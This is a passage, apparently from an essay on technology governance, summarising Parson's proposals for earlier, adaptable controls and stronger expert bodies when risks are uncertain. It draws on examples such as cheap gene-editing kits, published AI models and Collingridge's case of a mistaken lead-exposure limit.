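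Parson proposes three changes for cases where waiting for better knowledge is too dangerous. Experts should investigate more speculative risks, including how people might want to use a new ability, and state clearly how uncertain they are. Governments should be willing to impose controls earlier, sometimes on research, and to tighten or loosen them as they learn more. Governments should also give expert bodies more power to decide what the rules cover.

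The case for early controls is strongest for abilities that could soon reach many people. Parson's example is a gene-editing kit that costs about $200. Once thousands of hobbyists can design microbes at home, a government can do little to prevent harm. Published AI models raise a similar problem, though how serious it is depends on what they enable people to do.

Parson admits that these changes would sometimes make controls stricter than necessary, and that companies would need ways to challenge them. Elected politicians would also lose some power to experts. Collingridge would probably have worried about this, because he thought experts often became attached to their own conclusions. One of his examples was the leading American authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Expert bodies can update a rule faster than a legislature can, but only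 if they are willing to admit it was wrong.
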